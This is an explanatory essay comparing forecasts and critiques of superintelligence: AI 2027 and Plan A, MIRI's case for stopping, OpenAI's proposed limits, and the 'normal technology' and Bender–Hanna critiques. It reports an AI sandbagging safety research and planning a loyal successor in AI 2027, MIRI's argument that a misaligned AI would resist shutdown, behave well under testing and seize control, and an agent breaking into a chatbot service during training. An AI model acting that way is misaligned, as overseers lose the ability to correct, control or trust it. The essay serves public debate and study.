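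These figures don't address a different objection from Narayanan and Kapoor. They think nobody can build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. The forecasters have accepted a small part of this argument. Lifland makes his forecast somewhat later to allow for data shortages, and the team's model now includes the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement. Their colleague assumes a one-in-four chance that unforeseen steps, which can't run in parallel, would put at least six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. These changes add months to the forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor have decades in mind.

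### Getting round the barriers

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, because nobody has yet seen a superintelligence deal with a slow experiment or a reluctant official. MIRI concedes that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours couldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast. Similarly, a car 100 times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter, since the driver would still have to get through traffic and walk round the shop.

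MIRI replies that clever planners need fewer tests. Engineers who design space probes can't try ten versions a day, so they plan carefully and run simulations. A mind that thinks fast enough would find every test slow, and could plan all its work that way. It might also prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments with them can finish much faster than experiments with large equipment. Dario Amodei's essay has a more cautious version of this argument, in which AI overcomes the obstacles gradually, over years.

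Some people who expect superintelligence soon do account for institutions, though critics sometimes write as if they don't. In *AI 2027*, the US Department of Defense is slow to adopt AI because of its own bureaucracy and procurement rules. Kokotajlo also told Rodriguez that society would change much more slowly than the speed of AI suggests, because people would still think at human speed. He expects the real pace to fall somewhere between the two, and critics could more fairly object that he can't say where.

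### The AI Futures Project's scenario and plan

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Kokotajlo runs, wrote *AI 2027* using about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team hadn't chosen an ending in advance.

The main danger in the story comes from how OpenBrain trains its AI. The company rewards success at difficult tasks and tries to reward honesty, but when nobody can check an answer, the company can't tell an honest one from one that only looks honest. Agent-4, the September 2027 model, ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and advance AI, and it treats its developers' rules as a nuisance. When OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-4 plans to make the new model loyal to Agent-4.

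Researchers become suspicious when they slightly disrupt Agent-4's workings and it gets better at some safety research, as though it had been doing that work badly on purpose. But their evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In one ending the company races on and humanity dies out. In the other it slows down and people stay in control, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

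Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (June 2025) described AI 2027 as a scenario that "predicts" AI will beat humans at virtually every task within two years. The AI Futures Project considered 2027 only the most likely year, and in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) it objects that several newspapers implied it was confident of that date.

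Some newspapers also compared the team's old most likely year with a newer median. A forecaster might think 2027 is the single most likely year for AGI but see only a 50% chance of it by 2030. A reporter who quotes 2027 one year and 2030 the next would report a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed. The team admits it hadn't displayed its medians prominently.

Reading either ending of *AI 2027* as advice is also a mistake. The team prefers slowing down to racing but doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending. It published its recommendations in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". In this scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. Even readers who know not to treat *AI 2027* as a firm prediction could easily treat the 2040 date as one. The team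 puts the chance of its plan, or something like it, at only 5% to 20%.

Plan A has four principles. First, governments would gain time by banning sudden bursts of AI-driven AI research. Second, companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though Axios' *First look* reports that they could keep the model weights (the numbers that make up the finished system) secret. Third, AI would spread widely, so that no company or country had a monopoly. Fourth, the plan would be reversible. If it broke down, countries would destroy the data centres built since the agreement, because the computing power added during the delay would otherwise make a renewed race even faster than today's.

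The authors think countries could check on each other because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that are hard to hide. They expect monitoring equipment to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

"Slowdown" is a slightly misleading word for what Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe. He told Semafor that they are "not exactly de-growthers". In the mid-2030s, countries would pause AI development at systems that outperform top experts, but they would still let the economy double every year. By then only 8% of Americans would have paid work, and the rest would live on a dividend from AI's profits.

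Rodriguez asked why companies couldn't just fix each safety problem within a month or two of it appearing. Kokotajlo answered that the worst failures might stay hidden, since a capable AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to conceal them until it was too late to respond. He thinks human researchers might need more than a decade to solve the problem, or a few years with the help of a huge number of trustworthy AI researchers. Even if governments carried out Plan A, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

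The plan's politics are less plausible than its engineering. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will come to see AI as its authors do, and that a government that did might simply take over the companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending the right policy even to people who probably won't listen. That is a reasonable defence of publishing the plan, but it doesn't make the agreement more likely.

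### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. They made their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of MIRI, and both men reviewed *The Problem*, which Rob Bensinger mostly wrote, and which argues for the same conclusion. Its steps are roughly these:

1. AI can become far more capable than any human.
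2. To finish long and complicated tasks, an AI has to keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way.
3. Developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals or check what they are.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach for an AI that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and has more resources.
5. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reasons to take control from people, and it would be able to.
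6. Nobody could learn from this mistake and try again, so nobody should build superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

MIRI's example for the second step is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win. MIRI claims that any system good at long projects will behave similarly.

The third step is about present methods. *Resources for Chapter 2*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers design the process that trains an AI, but they don't write the resulting system and can't fully explain what it does. They can reward good behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. People ended up liking sugar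 and fat, which were once good signs of nourishing food, and later invented junk food.

The comparison with evolution has limits. MIRI grants that training is much less random, and developers can notice a problem and change the training. MIRI answers that they can correct only what they notice. An AI could behave well in every test because it has good goals or because it knows that it can't yet take over. MIRI says that watching a person win power in a board game doesn't show whether they would abuse real power. Reassuring test results are therefore weak evidence that an AI is safe, which also makes MIRI's argument hard to refute.

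The argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious or coming to hate us, though many people think it does. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "not necessarily" and adds that the book doesn't discuss machine consciousness. The chess engine Stockfish beats people without wanting anything in the way a person does. MIRI compares humanity to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders destroy without malice.

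MIRI thinks developers don't yet know how to give an AI any particular goal, however it is worded. People also describe the worry as a machine that follows a badly worded order too literally, like a genie, but MIRI thinks developers are still far from having that problem. MIRI expects that safe superintelligence can be built, but thinks finding out how could take several generations of researchers. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond strongly.

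Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. Under the law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with someone less able. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking what the weaker side has. After the car was invented, people didn't keep trading with horses, and they turned many of the surplus horses into glue.

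A more serious objection concerns the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. *The Problem* claims that AI overtakes human professionals at a task almost as soon as it becomes competitive with them. In the comments on LessWrong, one person offered to soften this to within "a handful of years." Another replied that the change would substantially complicate the argument for an AI takeover. It would, because researchers could spend those years studying human-level AI and using it for safety work.

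Plan A relies on having such a period. MIRI thinks it is unsound to use AI that may have the wrong goals to make its successors safe. Kokotajlo also assumes that the AIs doing research in his plan would be honest, so he and MIRI disagree mainly about whether people could verify their honesty in time. Their policies overlap more than the titles suggest, since both want international agreements and close monitoring of AI chips, and Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved.

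In the review *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises. A reader who wants to summarise the argument fairly will find it easier to number the steps from the essay than from the book.

### The leaders of the AI companies

The heads of the large AI companies expect enormous benefits if they can manage the risks. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compared AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America, which gradually freed people from hauling water and washing clothes by hand. OpenAI's *AI policy window* mentions new medicines, safer infrastructure and solutions to scientific problems unsolved for generations. It also calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

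OpenAI was more specific on 30 November 2026, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before taking its models past each threshold.

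Altman and Brockman give a different reason for a limit than MIRI does. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does exactly what its makers intend, if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Solving the problem in MIRI's third step would therefore not be enough for them.

They suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that gives the actual next word a one-in-eight chance on average (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. To pass the first threshold, a company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing, which OpenAI says has become harder as models have improved.

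The proposal doesn't specify a limit or a penalty. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, notes that the proposal also leaves open who would enforce the rules and what governments would do. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore make its AI much more capable without changing its score. OpenAI replies that perplexity would be only one of several measures. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says its details will matter a lot.

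MIRI's argument suggests the deeper objection that a company can't prove its safeguards are adequate just by testing an AI's behavior if the AI can behave well because it knows someone is watching. Monitoring would help only if it showed why the AI was behaving well.

Not everyone who expects superintelligence soon wants to build it as quickly as possible. MIRI and the AI Futures Project don't, and even the AI companies have become more cautious. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Amodei called for slower development in September 2026 and that Altman agreed. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI had planned to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* (2026), it now expects AI to do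 "a significant fraction" of its research by then, working alongside people.

OpenAI's proposal calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so it would be inaccurate to report that OpenAI wants to stop. The proposal presents common standards as a way for careful companies to keep going without falling behind, and OpenAI would benefit from rules that also bound its competitors. As evidence of its sincerity, OpenAI points out that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, a real sacrifice. The pause is some evidence, but it would be stronger if the company had not been having trouble at the time. InfoCom reports that TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, in one of which an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task.

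## Views that reject superintelligence as the frame

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon are usually called "AI sceptics", but the label covers at least two groups that disagree about a great deal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society profoundly, as electricity did, but over decades. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna don't think "AI" names a single technology. They argue that talk of superintelligence helps companies sell products and distracts people from the harm those products already do.

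Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label "AI sceptic". In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that only people in the Silicon Valley bubble could think their view sceptical, and that they expect larger effects on work than many economists who study the subject do. The label suits Bender better. In a 2025 review of *The AI Con*, her book with Hanna, the netwars reviewer writes that a 2021 paper Bender co-wrote "arguably founded AI-skepticism".

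Narayanan and Kapoor are partly responsible for the confusion. They published a book called *AI Snake Oil* in 2024 and used the same name for their newsletter until 2025, so many readers first knew them as debunkers.

### From a capability to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that a long chain of events separates a new AI capability from its effects on society, and that something limits the speed of every link. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the slides for a talk on the essay, divides the chain into four stages:

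| Stage | Example | How people measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Standard tests | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Building products | AI code editors | Studies of whether a tool helps people work | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and risky uses need safety checks |
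| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic, an American health-records software company, developed the tool and found it accurate in its own tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Among other facts, the tool relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they think have sepsis, so prescriptions are an excellent clue when the tool is tested on old records. They don't help on a ward, because the doctor who wrote the prescription has already noticed the problem.

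Epic's method passed its tests, but its product didn't work. Even with an accurate tool, nurses would have to learn which alarms to trust, and each hospital would have to decide who responds at night and who is liable when the tool misses a case.

The sepsis tool was far simpler than today's language models, so its failure is weak evidence about how well they would predict sepsis. A better system might have detected the problem with the antibiotics. But a hospital can't tell from a developer's tests whether a tool will work on its own wards, and finding out takes time however capable the tool is.

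Narayanan and Kapoor use the history of electrification as evidence that adaptation takes longest. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came once they had rearranged the whole factory around a production line. That required new buildings, new ways of hiring and training, and more freedom for workers.

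The slow stages also hold back the fast ones, because developers need to see how people use a product before they can improve it. Within a few hours, the program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not run unsafe cars on public roads.

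Radiology is their best-known modern case. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's prediction. One hospital's hiring could have many causes. Narayanan thinks radiologists' jobs don't seem to depend on any particular task that AI can't do, so a job may be more than the tasks that make it up.

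### Power, control and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to discuss how dangerous AI could become in terms of power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. Modern humans are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, but better tools and more knowledge let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to extend human abilities in the same way. They therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

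That comparison only helps if people add something to the partnership. In chess they add hardly anything, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit, and a person working with a chess program can do little better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor think most work isn't like chess, and they have made predictions about forecasting and persuasion that test this view.

The distinction between capability and power also shapes their view of safety. Suppose the sepsis tool had been excellent. The hospital could have let it alert a nurse, or let it order drugs by itself. The tool would be equally capable in both cases but have much more power in the second.

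People who fear superintelligence expect very capable AI to gain power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stop capable AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and they doubt that alignment can be the main way to keep AI safe. In their newsletter, they say that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard.

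One reason for their doubt is that harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. Someone who wants to steal an employee's password might ask a model to write a persuasive email. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the criminal plans the rest of the attack elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where the attack arrives, using email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

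The controls they favour mostly come from older kinds of engineering. A system gets access only to what its task requires, stops automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and takes actions that people can reverse. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or competitors who skipped the step would win. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

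MIRI's warning about an AI that behaves well only until it can take over applies here too. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They argue that an AI would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones, and that researchers can inspect its workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. This addresses the worry about an AI that is merely clumsy or too literal. It is less convincing for an AI that can recognise a test, because such an AI would behave well through a long series of minor tests.

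Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on organisations wanting to keep control of AI, and they present mixed evidence on this. Among self-driving car companies, the careful one, Waymo, did well, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence. But neither the market nor regulators made social media companies careful. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the difference is how easily people can trace harm to a product. A crash is easy to trace to a car, but it is hard to show that an algorithm made somebody miserable. Their analysis leaves out military AI, although armies may have strong reasons to give AI more power.

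They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could determine whether it is. This is easy to misreport as a claim that there is no risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

They recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Many of the measures would be useful whoever is right about AI, including protecting a free press and whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, and helping defenders use AI. They admit that other measures, such as encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

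"AI as Normal Technology" argues against nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because the policy concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If thousands of hospitals and banks relied on one company's model, a flaw in it would affect them all.

### What "normal" means

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal technology", they mean that people should treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Many readers take "normal" to mean minor, but Narayanan and Kapoor say their message isn't "nothing to see here, move along", and that powerful technologies such as cars and social media have usually had effects that nobody predicted. They write that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have made clear what they were arguing against. They also point out that they wrote "as normal technology", without "a",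 because they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* attributes to *AI as Normal Technology* a view of AI "as merely a new tool". That description is mostly fair, since the paper does call AI a tool and does say that people can stay in control of it without technical breakthroughs, but the critic added "merely". The critic also objects that the paper jumps from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. The paper's reasoning runs closer to the opposite direction. It assumes that AI resembles past technologies closely enough for the usual patterns, including gradual change, to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise. A critic would do better to attack that assumption.

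*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what is normal about a future Narayanan described, in which chief executives could seemingly leave most of their big decisions to AI. "Normal" describes how society takes up a technology, so it doesn't rule out very capable AI. But executives who accept whatever an AI recommends are close to the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, and it isn't clear that they would still be in control.

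Another mistake is to think the thesis depends on AI progress stalling. Interest in the essay surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to the thesis.

Evidence could prove their thesis wrong. They name the speed at which people adopt new AI applications as a key thing to watch, and in 2025 they wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. If hospitals and courts quickly handed such decisions to AI, that would seriously weaken their thesis. They have conceded that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would also count against it.

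### The theses of November 2026

When they announced their research organisation STABL, Kapoor and colleagues set out the newer version of this view in four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
2. The speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's capabilities will.
3. Existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
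4. Society needs many defences against AI's risks. Alignment is one of them, and resilience is the most neglected.

The first thesis is consistent with the 2025 essay, which already compared AI to electricity and called such technologies transformative. A reader who knew only the word "normal" might mistake this thesis for a change of mind. The second thesis restates the earlier argument about speed limits in one sentence.

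The 2026 version gives more weight to reform. The 2025 essay already criticised slow bureaucracies, but Narayanan and Kapoor now also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. The fourth thesis also sounds friendlier to alignment than the 2025 essay did, although they had already said then that they weren't against alignment.

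Their view of RSI has changed most clearly. In 2025 they thought it might be possible but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely. They now say they take it seriously, and the first question on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards it. They say they want to test the competing claims because their own model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of RSI. They think AI is improving much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones, and they plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended research.

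It is therefore accurate to say that they take RSI seriously, but not that they now expect it to produce superintelligence, because the four theses leave in place the claim that limits outside the AI system will restrain RSI.

### The case against "AI" as a category

In *The AI Con* (2025), quoted in Voices of VR's *Socratic Dialogue on the Future of AI XR*, Bender and Hanna write that "AI" is a marketing term used to make technologies seem similar to humans. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to the grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They needed a name that would tie together unrelated problems, appeal to funders and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

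Bender points out that people now use the term "AI" for programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend films, match faces and produce text. Using one word for all of these makes it sound as though a single flexible machine can do everything, and a success in biology then makes a chatbot look more trustworthy.

Bender's argument about language explains why chatbots in particular impress people. Listeners work out what a speaker is trying to say from what they know about the speaker and the situation, not just from the words. If someone deciding whether to take an umbrella asks you if it's raining and you say yes, they may conclude that you think they should take it, though you never said so. People interpret written text the same way, so they reflexively imagine a mind behind it. Bender argues that they do this even when a machine produced the text and there is no mind behind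 it.

Joseph Weizenbaum saw how strong this habit is when people used ELIZA, a chatbot he described in 1966. It followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists hoped to use it for therapy. Bender accepts that today's language models are much more complex, but argues that they still manipulate only the form of language, by modelling which words tend to follow which, and that users supply the meaning.

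She also objects to how companies treat the people behind these systems. "AI is always people," she and Hanna say. Companies train models on the work of writers and artists, often without consent or pay. Low-paid workers label the data and rate the answers, and others take over when a system fails. She cites workers in India who helped run Amazon's checkout-free shops. Translators have lost work and been offered the job of correcting machine translations instead, which pays less but isn't correspondingly easier.

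The argument about power is about who makes decisions and who answers for them. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot called Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts, to avoid corruption. Bender replies that if these decisions need judgment, elected officials who hand them to a chatbot are avoiding a duty. Citizens can challenge a minister's reasons, but an official who says the computer decided is harder to hold to account. Bender also describes AI as a way for companies and governments to gain power through surveillance, control of data and enormous data centres.

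In this view, people who promise a benign superintelligence and people who fear a hostile one make the same mistake. In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna describe "boosters" and "doomers" as flip sides of the same coin, since both draw attention to an imagined machine. Eye magazine quotes their book's complaint that people who worry about humanity's future should be working to cut carbon emissions, while the race for larger models uses more and more energy.

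The two groups do share an assumption, but MIRI wants to ban the machines that OpenAI wants to build. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna also argue that language models can't form an intent to wage war on humanity. That is a good reply to fears of malicious robots, but it doesn't answer MIRI, whose argument doesn't depend on malice. Bender and Hanna have reason to complain when others misdescribe their views, and MIRI could make the same complaint about this part of their case.

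### AGI as a research goal

In a related criticism, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that AGI is a bad goal for the field because people who use the term don't agree on what it means. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Press reports in 2024 described an agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could earn at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet one definition without meeting the other.

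The researchers list six ways the goal does damage. It creates an illusion of agreement. It encourages bad science, as when some researchers took a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". It presents choices about values as technical ones, and it lets money or luck determine what researchers pursue. It also lets developers put off saying what a "general" system is for. It shuts out people in other disciplines and in the communities that AI will affect, partly because few of them can afford the computing power.

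Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with many specific goals and let more people help choose them. They consider the reply that researchers could just define AGI better, and grant that some definitions avoid some of the problems. But they think the term is too hyped to rescue, and that a single grand goal conflicts with having many different ones. They don't argue that AGI is impossible or that AI will stop improving.

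Their point about definitions matters to anyone who compares forecasts, since two people can both give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and have different events in mind. But it doesn't apply equally to every forecast. *AI 2027* estimates when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. That question is fairly specific, and someone who dislikes the word "AGI" still has to answer it.

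### The objection that the systems work

Bender's claim that AI is a parlour trick has become harder to defend since *The AI Con* went to press in late 2024. Anthropic's employees report that AI greatly speeds up their programming. In the autumn, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. The correctness of a proof doesn't depend on whether a reader imagines a mind behind it. Bender also writes that the systems sold as AI are separate and purpose-built, but a single language model can now translate, write software and answer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that language models have made it relatively trivial to build a translation app.

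Bender answered earlier versions of this objection at the start of 2026, before the proofs appeared. In her article she argues that companies infer a general ability such as "reasoning" from a limited set of tests, without a theory of how the system produces the right answers. The people running the tests may see reasoning where the system is only predicting likely words. She wants researchers to test the systems severely before use, and she doesn't ask anyone to ignore what the systems do.

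In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) accepts that biologists have found protein-folding models useful, and notes that the models' makers built them on carefully constructed data. She objects when people use that success to defend chatbots. She says anyone who wants to call a product "AI" should have to show why it isn't "slop".

This argument is a good reply to someone who thinks protein folding proves that chatbots give sound medical advice. It works less well when the impressive results come from language models, as in programming. One can still doubt that such a model understands anything, but a company deciding whether to replace its programmers cares more about whether the code runs.

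Much of Bender's case doesn't depend on the systems failing. She notes that the stakes of facial recognition are high even when it is accurate, because accurate recognition lets governments track people better. Similarly, a translator loses bargaining power if the machine translates well. Showing that AI works answers her argument about the illusion but not her arguments about labour and power, which may become more urgent.

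### Where the two positions agree and conflict

Both groups think the word "AI" confuses people. Steinbrueck, in *Talking about ‘AI’*, quotes a thought experiment from *AI Snake Oil* in which people have only the word "vehicle" for everything from bicycles to spacecraft, and so can't discuss transport sensibly. Both groups also distrust test scores as a guide to usefulness. Bender tells people to ask whether a system's input contains enough information to produce the right output, and how its developers checked it. Asking either question might have revealed the sepsis tool's flaws before hospitals used it.

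They also worry about many of the same harms, including surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power. Narayanan recommends in one of his slides worrying about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence", and Bender could probably accept that as a summary of her priorities.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bender about whether people should use these systems. Narayanan and Kapoor call themselves enthusiastic early adopters and want governments to help AI spread. Bender encourages scholars to refuse to use it in teaching and research, and says each refusal makes the next one easier. Some doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a more serious use than transcribing notes but still well-founded, since even unreliable AI can help catch errors. Bender holds that chatbots aren't a suitable technology for finding information.

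Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Bender about how to define AI. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor asked, among other things, whether a system's behaviour emerged from examples and whether it makes decisions with some autonomy. Bender sides with the critic Ali Alkhatib, who replied that such technical criteria overlook what matters about AI. He defines AI as an ideological project that shifts authority from individuals to centralised power, and thinks claims about a machine's "autonomy" help justify that shift.

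Their views of future work conflict less openly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to earn a living by supervising AI, and describe this as a way for humans to stay in control. Bender describes people who already do such work, such as correcting translations or taking over remotely when a self-driving car gets stuck, and many of them are badly paid and easy to replace. Both could be true, because supervising a machine doesn't give workers a say in what the machine is used for or what the job pays.

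## A misread essay and a joint statement

In the summer of 2025, Scott Alexander answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the team behind *AI 2027*. His reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, quotes whole paragraphs of the original before disputing them. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* calls it "grumpy", though Alexander praised his opponents and described them as "maybe 75% allies". Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They did not doubt his good faith but felt he mostly talked past them. They decided against a point-by-point reply because they expected to talk past him too.

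The two teams weren't strangers. By the time Alexander wrote, Kokotajlo and Lifland had already debated Narayanan or Kapoor three times between them.

### Whether self-improvement is a crux

Alexander expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement (RSI) within 2 to 10 years. He thinks the resulting systems would be so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do would no longer matter. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he called this the key disagreement and noticed that it was "something of a sideshow" in their essay.

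In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor briefly argued against a view that Alexander's team didn't hold. They expressed doubt that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would arrive in a "singular, discontinuous moment". Alexander replied that his team doesn't expect such a moment either. It forecasts growth that is continuous but extremely fast, which he compared to the continuous but very steep face of Mount Everest.

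In September they explained that they had written so little about RSI because they expect the main obstacles to lie outside the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor had made an early version of this point in the essay. Just before the passage on research speed, they wrote that their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Alexander quoted that sentence and then argued about how fast AI research moves, although their argument didn't depend on it. He could have seen from the sentence he quoted that RSI wasn't their crux.

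But Narayanan and Kapoor made the sentence easy to overlook. They followed it with several paragraphs on why AI research might be slow, and a reader would naturally suppose that they thought its speed mattered. They also didn't say there what would hold back an AI that kept improving itself. They now concede that they "could have been much more explicit".

Alexander had also answered their actual position elsewhere in his post. He argued that AI companies face little regulation and know how to use AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay RSI. He added that a company with superintelligence could use it to get around other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This argument may be wrong, but it directly addresses the claim that the limits lie outside the system.

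### The limits of human forecasting

The misunderstanding about forecasting is harder to resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple software. They think much of the error in such forecasts is "irreducible", meaning it comes from chance. For instance, nobody can beat a 50% forecast for a fair coin. They wrote that people were already close to the limit of accuracy.

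Alexander agreed that a limit exists but saw no reason for it to be at the human level. He argued that there is no single human level, because the best forecaster in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million. Forecasting methods also improve. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began the work that identified "superforecasters", who outperformed the previous best, and websites later found better ways to combine many people's estimates. Alexander suggested that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits. His point that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected them for forecasting, came only after these arguments.

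In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor quoted the savanna paragraph and said his response "focuses on human biological limits". They asked whether he thought they believed a time-travelling savanna-dweller could predict elections. The savanna paragraph did miss their point. Their essay has a section headed "Human ability is not constrained by biology", in which they count tools and knowledge as part of what people can do.

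Their summary of Alexander was unfair too. They quoted his savanna paragraph accurately but turned it into a weak man. Readers who know his post only from their newsletter would think his case rested on evolution, and wouldn't learn that he had discussed Tetlock or the forecasting websites. They did mention that he stresses how human performance changes, and replied that this was central to their own thesis.

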